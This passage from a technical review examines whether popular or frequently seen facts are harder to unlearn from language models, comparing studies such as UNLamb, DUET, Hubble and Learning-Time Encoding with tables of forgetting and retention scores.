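Capitals and books make better comparisons than the mixed set because all the questions in each set have the same form. The evidence is weakest for books, perhaps because the book groups had the smallest ratio between their counts, or because of errors such as listing *Othello* among the rare titles. The weaker evidence for books could also mean that the clear result for the mixed set is partly due to the kinds of question in each group.

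"High" and "low" also depend on the kind of fact. The typical high-count book, at 21,362, would be in the low-count range for capitals, which runs up to 44,341. The results support a ranking within each kind of fact, but not a general threshold above which facts are hard to unlearn.

Another difficulty is that the checkpoint had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example questions and answers. Krishnan and colleagues left the SFT data out of their counts because Dolma is so much larger. But SFT comes after pretraining and uses the same question format as the unlearning. In the 1-billion-weight models that Wei and colleagues trained, passages inserted only during the first quarter of pretraining had left no measurable memory by the end, while passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread evenly. A few questions about Paris in the SFT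 data might therefore matter more than the same number of mentions in Dolma.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate exposure from fame in natural text. Nik Khah counted exact copies of 747 sentences from six novels in two corpora, one used to train OLMo-2 and the other to train Pythia. The two sets of counts correlated at only 0.15, so some sentences were common in one corpus and rare in the other. Nik Khah could therefore compare the two models on the same sentence and test whether the one that had seen it more often predicted it better. It did, but only slightly. Among sentences from the same book, the correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

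The signal became strong only above roughly a thousand copies, where the two corpora agreed on which sentences were common because these were famous lines. The high-count facts in OLMo may be comparable. Their median counts run from about 21,000 to 1.7 million, although these are counts of two names occurring near each other, not of identical sentences. Facts that common also differ from rare ones in how much people discuss them, quote them and connect them with other facts, and no reanalysis of a single corpus can remove those differences.

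In an appendix, Nik Khah also tested unlearning on the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 and found that a sentence's resistance to GA carried no information beyond its loss before unlearning. This suggests that some apparent effects of frequency may disappear once researchers compare texts that the model predicts equally well at the start. It does not refute Krishnan and colleagues, who tested facts in other wordings and formats.

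How hard an example is to unlearn may also depend on the pathways the model uses to process it. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng and Agarwal (2026) use these pathways in the original model to score how hard each example will be to unlearn. Easy examples relied on shorter pathways in the early and middle layers, and hard ones on longer pathways nearer the output. Frequency might shape those pathways, but computing the score doesn't require knowing it.

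### Other experiments with assigned counts

An earlier experiment also assigned exposure counts, but its results were less clear. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 220 million weights to translate between English and German. They added three sets of 512 sentence pairs to the training data, repeating each set 1, 10 or 100 times, and did the same with three sets of random ten-character strings. They also trained a reference model without these additions. They then applied GA to one set at a time and measured forgetting and translation quality.

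As expected, sentences repeated more often had a stronger trace in the model before unlearning. To check that this did not depend on which sentences were in each set, the researchers trained another model with the sets' frequencies swapped and saw the same general pattern. According to the paper's introduction to the experiments, removing examples that are more memorised does more damage, but the detailed results do not clearly show this for repetition. Sentences that were hard for the reference model to predict had slightly better trade-offs between forgetting and quality, and among sentences repeated 100 times, these also tended to be the most memorised.

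The kind of text made a more visible difference. One pass of GA over ordinary sentences reduced their trace to the minimum but harmed translation, while one pass over the random strings left some trace and hardly affected translation. Baluta and colleagues explain the damage by showing that similar training sentences were forgotten along with the targets. Their experiment tested whole sentences in a small translation model, so it is only indirect evidence about facts, but it does not support the idea that repetition always makes removal harder.

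*Scrub It Out!* (2025) offers similar evidence for computer code. It took sensitive strings that the code model CodeParrot had memorised and grouped them by how often they were duplicated. Removing the highly duplicated strings only slightly affected the model's overall performance, perhaps because the copies were redundant. However, the duplicates occurred naturally, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in OLMo.

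No later study appears to have set how often different facts appeared in pretraining and then compared how well they could be unlearned. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) came close, running ten experiments inside a single pretraining run, with models of up to 2.7 billion weights. One experiment added the news articles from the MUSE unlearning benchmark to the training data, but the paper's main results concern the other experiments.

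Wei and colleagues tested unlearning in the *Hubble* models, but only on passages and biographies that they had inserted 256 times. They kept the count constant, citing Krishnan and colleagues, so that differences in exposure would not distort their comparison of methods. They tried to remove half of these texts from the 8-billion-parameter model while keeping the other half. None of the three methods, which included RMU, reached the target, and all three damaged the texts that the model was supposed to keep. This shows that heavily repeated text is hard to remove precisely, but not that repetition is the reason, because the experiment had no low-count group for comparison.

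The same public models could supply the missing comparison, because their training data also includes texts inserted 1, 4, 16 and 64 times. Wei and colleagues measured how well the model's loss separates inserted biographies from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The score was 0.54 after one copy, 0.65 after four, 0.90 after sixteen and 1.0 after sixty-four. Most of the increase therefore happens below 64 exposures, a range that Krishnan and colleagues' biography experiment did not cover.

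## Popular and rare real-world facts compared

Krishnan and colleagues counted facts in an open corpus and found that frequent knowledge was harder to unlearn. Outside researchers can't make such counts for models such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, so Borisiuk and colleagues tested those models using popularity instead. They built two benchmarks of questions about real facts, UNLamb and DUET, and concluded from both that popular facts are harder to remove. In many of their own measurements, however, popular facts were easier to remove. The result depends on the unlearning method, how strongly it is applied, and whether the researchers fine-tuned the model on the facts beforehand.

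### UNLamb

UNLamb contains 11,600 questions from an earlier trivia collection called PopQA, ranked by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. For a 10% forget set, Borisiuk and colleagues took either the 1,160 most popular facts or the 1,160 least popular ones, and used the 80% in neither group as the retain set. They fine-tuned each model on all 11,600 questions and answers for five passes. They then applied GA, GD, NPO or RMU for two passes to make the model unlearn one forget set. Both stages used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

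According to the paper's abstract, popular entities are harder to remove from larger models, and rare facts are much easier to remove without side effects. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the 10% forget sets. A lower score for the targets means more forgetting.

| Model | Method | Rare targets | Retain set | Popular targets | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
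| | GA | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| | GD | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| | NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| | RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |
| Gemma, 7 billion weights | Before unlearning | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| | GA | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| | GD | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| | NPO | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| | RMU | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

On Llama, GA and NPO removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones. GD and RMU did the opposite, and after GD the model still answered almost every popular question. On Gemma, every method except RMU removed very few of the popular facts, while all four removed about a third or more of the rare ones. If "harder" means that more facts remain after the same number of steps, popular facts were harder to unlearn on Gemma under every method and on Llama under GD and RMU, but easier on Llama under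 GA and NPO.

GA did not work well on Llama, because the model also lost more than half of its score on the facts it was supposed to keep. In examples of this kind of failure, the model answers "LaBaguette" when asked for the capital of France and "coffee coffee!!!!" when asked for the atomic number of hassium. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. After GA on the popular facts, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 0.670 to 0.659. The loss was mostly limited to the kind of question used in fine-tuning.

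### Weak and strong unlearning

Whether popular or rare facts are harder to unlearn also depends on how much the method updates the model. With a 5% forget set, which means fewer updates in two passes, all four methods left more of the popular facts than of the rare ones on Llama. GA left popular facts at 0.993 and rare ones at 0.905, and RMU left them at 0.962 and 0.781. With a 15% forget set, GA with a low learning rate (the size of each update) reduced popular facts to 0.499 but rare ones only to 0.941. Doubling the learning rate nearly erased both groups and the retain set.

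Borisiuk and colleagues found a similar reversal when they varied λ, the weight on the retain loss, in GD.

| λ | Rare targets | Retain set | Popular targets | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The score for rare facts changes gradually, whereas that for popular facts stays near 1 under weak pressure and then drops steeply. Popular facts would appear harder to unlearn than rare ones at λ = 0.6, but easier at λ = 0.2.

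The paper also says that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings to reach the same reduction, but this holds only for RMU and for the weakest settings. With the 15% forget set, popular facts fell further than rare ones under NPO at all three learning rates tested, and under GD at the two higher ones. These results relate to the first meaning of "harder", the number of steps needed, although the researchers varied step size more than the number of steps.

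### Damage at equal forgetting

Borisiuk and colleagues argue that removing popular facts causes more collateral damage than removing rare ones. Their main example is GA on Llama, where the retain score fell to 0.409 for popular targets and 0.867 for rare ones. But GA removed 81% of the target score in the popular run and only 35% in the rare run, so the extra damage may simply come from the extra forgetting.

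Some runs did reach similar levels of forgetting for popular and rare facts. In the λ experiment, GD took popular facts to 0.68 with a retain score of 0.94, and rare facts to 0.71 with a retain score of 0.90. NPO with the 15% forget set took popular facts to 0.059 at one learning rate and rare facts to 0.047 at a higher one. The retain scores were 0.223 and 0.187, which is heavy damage in both cases. In these comparisons, removing popular facts did no more damage than removing rare ones.

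RMU is the exception. With the 10% forget set, on both Llama and Gemma, it removed a smaller share of the popular facts than of the rare ones, yet unlearning the popular facts did more damage to the retain set. This is the best support in UNLamb for the claim that popular facts are harder to remove cleanly.

All of these comparisons use one random seed and, at each size, one popular and one rare forget set. *PreUnlearn* (2026) applied unlearning to 100 forget sets and found that the damage varied among them. A gap of a few hundredths between two sets is therefore weak evidence about the effect of popularity. GA's large gap on Llama is less likely to be chance, but it comes from runs that differ in how much the model forgot.

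The evidence also doesn't show that the effect grows steadily with model size. Even after fine-tuning, the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights scored only 0.160 and 0.211 on the rare facts, compared with 0.969 for the largest model, so the smaller models had little rare knowledge to remove. In the 3-billion-weight model, GD and NPO left about 65% of the starting score for popular facts and less than a quarter of it for rare ones, but NPO had the opposite effect in the largest model. Borisiuk and colleagues treat the 8-billion-weight model as the smallest that gives a meaningful comparison.

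### Fine-tuning gives rare facts fresh exposure

The most serious problem with UNLamb is that the model learned the popular and rare facts in different ways before unlearning started. The original Llama model knew hardly any of the rare facts, but after five passes of fine-tuning it scored 0.973 on them and 0.999 on the popular ones, using the 15% sets. The two groups then looked almost equally well known, but the model had learned many of the popular facts in pretraining, from a variety of documents, and nearly all of the rare ones in fine-tuning, from the same questions that the unlearning method would then target.

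The experiment therefore compares facts learned in both pretraining and fine-tuning with facts learned almost entirely in fine-tuning, so it no longer isolates the effect of pretraining frequency. A rare fact that has just appeared five times in fine-tuning is quite different from a birthplace that appeared once among trillions of pretraining tokens.

This confound could bias the result in either direction. Recent training could leave the rare facts unusually well memorized, since passages were easier to extract from the *Hubble* models when they appeared late in training. Or the new knowledge could be easy to reverse, because it depends on one question format and a small set of added weights.

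On Gemma, fine-tuning left a large gap between the groups, with scores of 0.46 and 0.91. This comparison keeps more of the natural difference in familiarity, and popular facts were harder to unlearn. But a model that has only partly learned a group of answers may lose them after little unlearning, whether or not they were rare in pretraining.

Researchers can skip fine-tuning if they look for less popular facts that the model already knows. Otherwise, the model would have almost no rare facts to forget. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does this with a dataset called Less Prominent Facts, which contains real knowledge from pretraining that is less interconnected than, for example, knowledge about Harry Potter. DUET also selects facts that the model already knows, both popular and rare.

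### DUET: the same facts with and without fine-tuning

Borisiuk and colleagues built DUET from about 57,000 Wikidata facts. They asked the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model about each one and kept the 28,600 for which its answer was close enough in meaning to the reference. (In the abstract they posted in February 2026, they call the benchmark DUAL.) For the main experiments, they used the 482 most popular and the 482 least popular facts about cities as forget sets.

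They then ran the same unlearning methods on the pretrained Llama model that Meta released and on a copy that they had fine-tuned on all 28,600 facts. This tests the confound directly, because the facts and the methods are the same for both models. Besides ROUGE-L, they used a DeepSeek language model to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. The table shows judged accuracy before and after unlearning, and the share of the starting accuracy that remained.

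| Starting model | Method | Rare facts | Share left | Popular facts | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | GA | 0.584 → 0.368 | 63% | 0.915 → 0.804 | 88% |
| | GD | 0.584 → 0.358 | 61% | 0.915 → 0.817 | 89% |
| | NPO | 0.584 → 0.349 | 60% | 0.915 → 0.793 | 87% |
| Fine-tuned | GA | 0.773 → 0.507 | 66% | 0.862 → 0.261 | 30% |
| | GD | 0.773 → 0.572 | 74% | 0.862 → 0.254 | 29% |
| | NPO | 0.773 → 0.521 | 67% | 0.862 → 0.276 | 32% |

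In the pretrained model, the popular facts were harder to remove than the rare ones under all three methods. In the fine-tuned model, the popular facts lost more than twice as much of their accuracy as the rare ones. Fine-tuning hardly changed the share of rare knowledge that remained after unlearning, but it made the popular facts far easier to remove. A benchmark that fine-tunes the model first can therefore produce the opposite result to one that doesn't.

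The reversal also appeared without LoRA. When Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights and then applied GA, the ROUGE-L score for popular facts fell from 0.998 to 0.439, while the score for rare facts fell only from 0.994 to 0.991. The reversal also extended beyond cities. In a test that mixed several kinds of fact, GA on the LoRA-tuned model left popular facts at 0.461 and rare ones at 0.651, with almost the same score on the retain set (0.736 and 0.729).

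UNDIAL, a gentler method, gave a different result, much as weak settings did in UNLamb. It trains the model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions, in which the unwanted answers are less likely. On the fine-tuned Llama, it reduced the ROUGE-L score from 0.987 to 0.648 for rare facts, but only from 0.935 to 0.865 for popular ones.

Gemma also departs from the pattern. In the pretrained Gemma model, GA reduced judged accuracy on popular facts from 0.561 to 0.148, but it also more than halved accuracy on the retain set. After fine-tuning, GD and NPO only slightly reduced accuracy on popular facts, from 0.907 to 0.886 and 0.887, but cut accuracy on rare facts from 0.770 to less than 0.33. So fine-tuning made popular facts easier to remove from Llama but, under GD and NPO, harder to remove from Gemma.

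Part of the difference may come from how DUET selects its facts. Borisiuk and colleagues kept facts that Llama knew, and the pretrained Gemma had a judged accuracy of only 0.212 on the rare ones. After GA, accuracy rose to 0.369 while ROUGE-L fell by almost half. Pretrained Gemma's results on rare facts are close to uninterpretable because it knew so little at the start and the two measures moved in opposite directions.

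Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the facts before unlearning, because it makes forgetting smoother and easier to tune. For popular facts, this could make unlearning look more successful than it is. Fine-tuning teaches the model another way to produce each answer, and unlearning might remove mainly that new way while older knowledge survives elsewhere in the weights. DUET cannot rule this out, since it uses direct questions and includes no relearning test. In *ShadowBench* (2026), NPO cut Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L score on direct questions from 0.311 to 0.112, but accuracy on a test of indirect associations fell only from 100% to 65%.

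### A score that rose during unlearning

In DUET, GA raised the pretrained Llama's ROUGE-L score on popular facts from 0.766 to 0.918, even though GA is meant to make the right answers less likely. GD and NPO raised it by similar amounts. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal acted as further fine-tuning on familiar knowledge, and they call this unintended relearning.

Judged accuracy fell from 0.915 to 0.804 under GA, and by about as much under the other two methods, whereas it should have risen if the model had relearned the facts. It is also hard to see how training that lowers the probability of "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland could teach the model that fact.

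A change in the form of the answers explains both movements better. Before unlearning, judged accuracy was 0.15 higher than ROUGE-L, so the model must often have given acceptable answers that were worded differently from the reference. After unlearning, it was 0.11 lower, so many answers must have contained the reference words but been judged wrong. For example, the reference answer to the DUET question "What is the country of Cayenne?" is "France". The reply "French Guiana" would score zero on ROUGE-L, although a judge might accept it. The reply "France, Germany, Spain" would contain the whole reference answer without answering the question.

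*Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples of both errors in answers to TOFU questions. In DUET, the judge's fluency ratings fell from 0.899 to 0.742 after GA on the popular facts, another sign that the form of the answers had changed.

The judge also makes mistakes. Before unlearning, the fine-tuned model scored 0.987 on ROUGE-L for rare facts but only 0.773 on judged accuracy, so the judge must have rejected many answers that matched the reference almost word for word. It is probably too strict in places, but that alone would not produce a consistent fall across three methods. The results for popular facts in the pretrained model contradict a claim by Borisiuk and colleagues, in an early version of the paper, that ROUGE reliably reflects correctness in this setting.

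Another measurement in the paper counts against relearning. Borisiuk and colleagues ranked all the tokens the pretrained model might produce next and recorded the rank of the correct one. After GA, its average rank worsened from 34 to 42 for popular facts and from 9 to 230 for rare ones. If the model had relearned the popular facts, their average rank should have improved. The larger drop for rare facts also fits the judged answers, in which popular facts survived better. These averages are weaker evidence than the judged answers, though, because a few extreme cases can dominate them and because in the fine-tuned model they improved even as the answers got worse.

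DUET's pretrained results therefore support the claim that more of a popular fact remains after the same number of unlearning steps, because judged accuracy falls less for popular facts. The rise in ROUGE-L is not evidence for this claim. Printing the model's answers before and after unlearning would be the simplest way to show what happened to their form.

### Collateral damage around well-connected entities

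Unlearning a fact about a popular entity could cause more collateral damage because the model knows more facts about that entity, largely regardless of how often it saw any one of them. For example, a model knows more facts about France than about a village, so an update that disturbs its knowledge of France can damage more of them.

Damage tends to be worse close to the target. When *PreUnlearn* applied GA to Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the material closest to the forget set, 3.8-fold on material further away and 2.4-fold on the most distant material. UNLamb shows a weaker version of this pattern. After GA on popular facts, Llama scored 0.318 on other questions about the same subjects and 0.409 on the retain set as a whole.

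In *The Curse of Popularity*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of connections in models trained from scratch on invented knowledge. They created 200 entities and 50 kinds of relation, and wrote each fact as a three-word sentence made up of a subject, a relation and an object. They gave each entity and relation five interchangeable names so that the models would learn the facts and not just the strings. They used two sets of facts, one with connections spread fairly evenly among the entities and one in which, as in the real world, a few entities had a great many connections and most had few.

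After training, the models answered about 99% of the questions correctly. Takahashi and colleagues then deleted one fact at a time using ROME, which edits a single fact by slightly changing the weights of one layer. They replaced the fact's object with a special "deleted" entity and measured how much accuracy fell across all the facts.

In the uneven set, deleting a fact did more damage when its subject had more connections. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on the model's depth. In the even set, it was only 0.21 to 0.30, perhaps partly because the entities there varied less in their number of connections.

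These side effects were small in absolute terms, although Takahashi and colleagues call them catastrophic. The worst single deletion reduced accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the average loss was at most 0.09 points. They argue that such losses would add up in a real model, which stores far more facts. That depends on whether the loss stays proportional to the total amount of knowledge, which an experiment with 200 entities cannot show.

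The correlation could also arise simply because some entities account for more of the facts than others. ROME identifies the fact to edit by its subject, so the edit may disturb other facts about that subject. If one entity accounts for 1% of all the facts and the edit damages most of that entity's facts, overall accuracy will fall by nearly one percentage point, even if those facts are no harder to remove than others. Takahashi and colleagues did not separately report how much of the damage was to facts about the edited subject.

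Their experiment is therefore about how connected an entity is, not strictly about exposure count. It supports the third meaning of "harder", greater damage for the same amount of forgetting, because each run deleted exactly one fact. But ROME makes one targeted edit, whereas GA and related methods update the model repeatedly on hundreds of facts. In UNLamb, the matched runs with those methods showed no extra damage from unlearning popular facts.

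Overlap between training examples may explain collateral damage more generally. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) argues mathematically that when examples share strong features, their gradients point in similar directions, so forgetting one example disturbs many others. Facts about a famous country may overlap in this way, although the argument is about training data in general and doesn't mention popularity.

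### Unusual data leave larger traces

Research on privacy raises the opposite worry, that unusual data are the hardest to remove. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the creators of *Hubble*, tested this in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* using Enron emails, many of which contain phone numbers. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the collection, while Allentown's, 484, appears once.

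Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and then removed 1% of them in three versions of the experiment. In the first, they chose the emails at random. In the second, they used the same emails but replaced each area code with the rarest one before training, so nothing else differed. In the third, they chose emails that naturally contained the rarest codes.

They measured success by comparison with a model retrained without the removed emails. An attack tries to tell these emails from unseen ones using the model's loss, and A is its score, where 0.5 is chance. Privacy leakage is then

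leakage = (A for the unlearned model − A for the retrained model) / A for the retrained model

Zero is ideal. A positive value means that traces remain, and a negative one means that unlearning went too far. The results for GA on GPT-2 were:

| Emails removed | Leakage before unlearning | Leakage after GA | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.190 | 0.089 | 47% |
| The same emails with the rarest area code | 0.283 | 0.140 | 49% |
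| Emails with naturally rare area codes | 0.340 | 0.127 | 37% |

Emails with unusual codes left larger traces after unlearning. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in most of their tests, which covered several methods, attacks and kinds of personal detail. The difference was usually at least 20%. They conclude that tests on randomly chosen data underestimate the privacy risk for minorities, which they define as any group of records with an under-represented attribute.

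The table also shows that the gap existed before unlearning began. GA removed about the same share of the traces from the altered emails as from the originals, and a larger share from the naturally unusual ones. The unusual emails were harder to unlearn in that more traces remained at the end, mainly because the model had memorised them more strongly at the start. But another method, which retrains only the last few layers, removed a smaller share of the traces from unusual emails, leaving 36% for the naturally unusual ones and 14% for the random ones.

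With Llama-2, GA pushed all three groups well past the target, to leakages of −0.562 for random emails, −0.430 for the altered ones and −0.464 for the naturally unusual ones. The random emails ended furthest from the retrained model. Leakage changed by a similar amount in every group, between 0.62 and 0.67, which again suggests that the groups differed more in their initial leakage than in how much GA changed it.

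### Why common and unusual data can both be hard to remove

This result is compatible with popular facts being harder to unlearn, because "rare" means something different in each case. In the biography experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, a rare fact was one that appeared fewer times in training. Wei and colleagues trained the model on every email the same number of times and varied how unusual one detail was. The model initially assigns an unexpected detail a low probability, so the training update on it is larger. A model can therefore memorize an unusual record more strongly per exposure, while it memorizes popular facts strongly through many exposures.

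The studies also have different goals, similar to the distinction Triantafillou and colleagues draw between unlearning and untraining. UNLamb and DUET count unlearning as successful when the model stops giving the answer, while Wei and colleagues count it as successful when the model matches one that never saw the email. Common content can be the hardest to remove by the first standard and the easiest by the second. For example, removing an email with a Houston number requires little change by the second standard, because a model retrained without that email still predicts Houston numbers from thousands of others. Those other emails would make it very difficult to stop the model from producing the Houston area code at all, as the first standard requires.

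*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates facts that several Wikipedia articles share from facts the model learned from a single article. It then divides the single-article facts by whether a model retrained without the article can still predict them. Someone who asks for an article to be removed can reasonably expect the model to lose only the facts that the retrained model could not predict.

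## Facts learned in many wordings and contexts

Facts that several Wikipedia articles share appear more often than single-article facts, and they also appear in more varied wordings and contexts because different writers describe them. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, too, the people who appeared more often had both more biographies and more wordings.

Varied wording could make a fact harder or easier to unlearn, and the two outcomes seem equally plausible. Suppose a model has read "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". If it has learned the two sentences as separate associations, an unlearning method has to suppress both, and each further wording adds another. But several wordings might instead lead the model to store the fact as a single association with Reid Perry, which it can use however the question is worded. Weakening that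 association could then stop the model from recalling the fact under any wording.

### One wording or three

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri tested both predictions in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (ICLR 2026). They used 862 invented facts, written as sentences, about the lives and families of 100 people, and TOFU's questions and answers about fictitious authors. They fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same facts in four ways: with one wording for every fact, with three wordings only for the facts they would later remove, with three only for the facts they would keep, and with three for all. ChatGPT-4o wrote the rewordings.

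They applied GA for up to 75 steps or subtracted task vectors of increasing size to unlearn 100 of the facts about people, or 40 of those about authors. The unlearning text described each fact in one or three wordings that were absent from training. They tested the models with other wordings that were also absent from training, measuring the probability of the correct completion.

Stronger unlearning removes more of the targets but also damages more of the retained facts, so Wu and colleagues compared whole curves instead of single runs. They divided each score by its value before unlearning, so that every model starts at 1 for both targets and retained facts. They then plotted the retained score against the target score as unlearning became stronger, and calculated the area under the curve. Suppose that 70% of the retained knowledge is left when half of the target knowledge has gone, and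 that both eventually reach zero. With straight lines between these points,

area = ½ × (1 + 0.7)/2 + ½ × (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.6

If both scores fell at the same rate, the area would be 0.5, and the method would not be selective. A method that erased only the targets would score 1. The area therefore reflects the third meaning of "harder", the collateral damage at a given level of forgetting. It doesn't measure the number of steps or how fast the facts return.

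The table gives the areas for Llama 2 (7 billion weights), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). The first number in each cell is for unlearning with one new description of each fact, and the second is for unlearning with three.

| Model and facts | Method | One wording for all | Three for targets only | Three for retained facts only | Three for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, people | GA | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
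| | Task vector | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.72 |
| Gemma 2, people | GA | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
| | Task vector | 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| Qwen3, people | GA | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.64 |
| | Task vector | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.71 |
| Llama 2, authors | GA | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
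| | Task vector | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Qwen3, authors | GA | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| | Task vector | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.62 |

Rewording only the targets made them harder to remove cleanly in 19 of the 20 comparisons and lowered the area by an average of 0.03. On the simplified curve above, that drop would mean keeping 64% instead of 70% of the other knowledge at the halfway point. Rewording only the retained facts raised the area by an average of 0.04, and rewording everything raised it by 0.03. GD, which Wu and colleagues tried only on Llama 2, showed much the same pattern. With one new description of each fact about people, its areas were 0.636, 0.582, 0.643 and 0.639, in the order of the table's columns. For the authors, they were 0.584, 0.577, 0.633 and 0.636.

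The effects are small, and the 0.01 differences for Llama 2 on the authors are too small to mean much alone. But the direction of the effects is very consistent across three model families and three methods.

### Wording or repetition?

Facts with three wordings also got three times the exposure. Wu and colleagues trained every version of a model for the same number of passes. For Llama 2 this was five, so it was trained on a fact with one wording five times and a fact with three wordings fifteen times. The experiment did not include a version trained on three identical copies, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from repetition alone. Wu and colleagues describe the comparison as covering frequency as well as wording.

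Much of the table fits a simple explanation based on relative strength, in which the facts that had less training weaken first, whether they are the targets or the facts to be retained. This explanation does not require separate routes for separate wordings.

It does not explain why rewording everything helped. If the two one-sided effects added up, the area would have risen by about 0.01, but it rose by 0.03. The extra gain is some evidence that varied wording produces a better organised representation, which an unlearning method can target more easily. Wording changed what the models learned. On unseen descriptions of the people, Llama 2 gave the correct completion an average probability of 0.47 after training on one wording and 0.68 after training on three, although it had fitted its training sentences almost equally well in both cases.

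But the gain is less certain on an absolute measure. Wu and colleagues also recorded how much retained knowledge was left, without dividing by the starting value, when the target score reached 0.1. For Llama 2 on the facts about people, using GA and one new description, this was 0.16 when every fact had one wording and 0.15 when every fact had three. Using task vectors and three descriptions, it rose from 0.22 to 0.25. The gap was much clearer between rewording only the targets, which left 0.12 with GA and 0.13 with task vectors, and rewording only the retained facts, which left 0.21 and 0.30. The evidence is therefore stronger for the harm from rewording only the targets than for the benefit from rewording everything.

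The fact that Paris is the capital of France probably appeared in the model's pretraining data in more wordings than almost any fact the model is supposed to keep. Removing it therefore resembles the condition in which only the target facts had three wordings. Removing an obscure person's birthplace is more like the condition in which only the retained facts had three wordings.

### Why the first version pointed the other way

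The June 2025 preprint of the same study gave a different impression, that well-paraphrased facts are easier to remove, because it compared only one wording for every fact with three for every fact. It reported that, across four pairings of model and dataset, paraphrasing did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons. It recommended rewording fine-tuning data to make later unlearning more effective. However, the retained facts in those models were just as well paraphrased as the facts to be removed.

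Half of the 48 comparisons used an area that is not normalised for how much each model knew at the start. Models trained on several wordings knew more at the start, which gives them an advantage on that measure. All the exceptions occurred in comparisons that used the normalised area.

Given the later version's results, varied wording may also account, along with repetition, for part of the 20-point gap that Krishnan and colleagues found in biography completion. Only a sixth of their invented people had ten biographies each, so removing a detail about one of them is closer to the condition in which only the targets had several wordings. In the preprint, variety seemed to help unlearning, so it could hardly explain why their frequent people were harder to unlearn.

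In both versions of the study, the models learned the facts in fine-tuning, which is a major limitation here. Wu and colleagues trained on the sentences about people with the same objective that developers use in pretraining, but they leave pretraining to future work. Borisiuk and colleagues found on DUET that fine-tuning reversed the difference between popular and rare facts in Llama, which is a good reason not to assume that the pattern carries over to pretraining.

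### Facts embedded in passages

Web text rarely gives each fact its own sentence, so Wu and colleagues also trained models on paragraphs that each gave all the facts about one person, again in three versions. They then tried to remove the same 100 randomly chosen facts. Most paragraphs would have contained both facts to remove and facts to keep.

They varied this set-up in two ways. In one, they chose ten people and removed everything about them, so that the forget set followed the boundaries between passages. In the other, they went back to the random targets but built each paragraph from separate sentences with one fact in each. The areas for the facts about people, with one and three new descriptions as before, were:

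| Model | Method | No passages (three wordings) | Mixed passages | Whole passages removed | One fact per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GA | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| | Task vector | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 | GA | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| | Task vector | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
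| Qwen3 | GA | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| | Task vector | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.59 |

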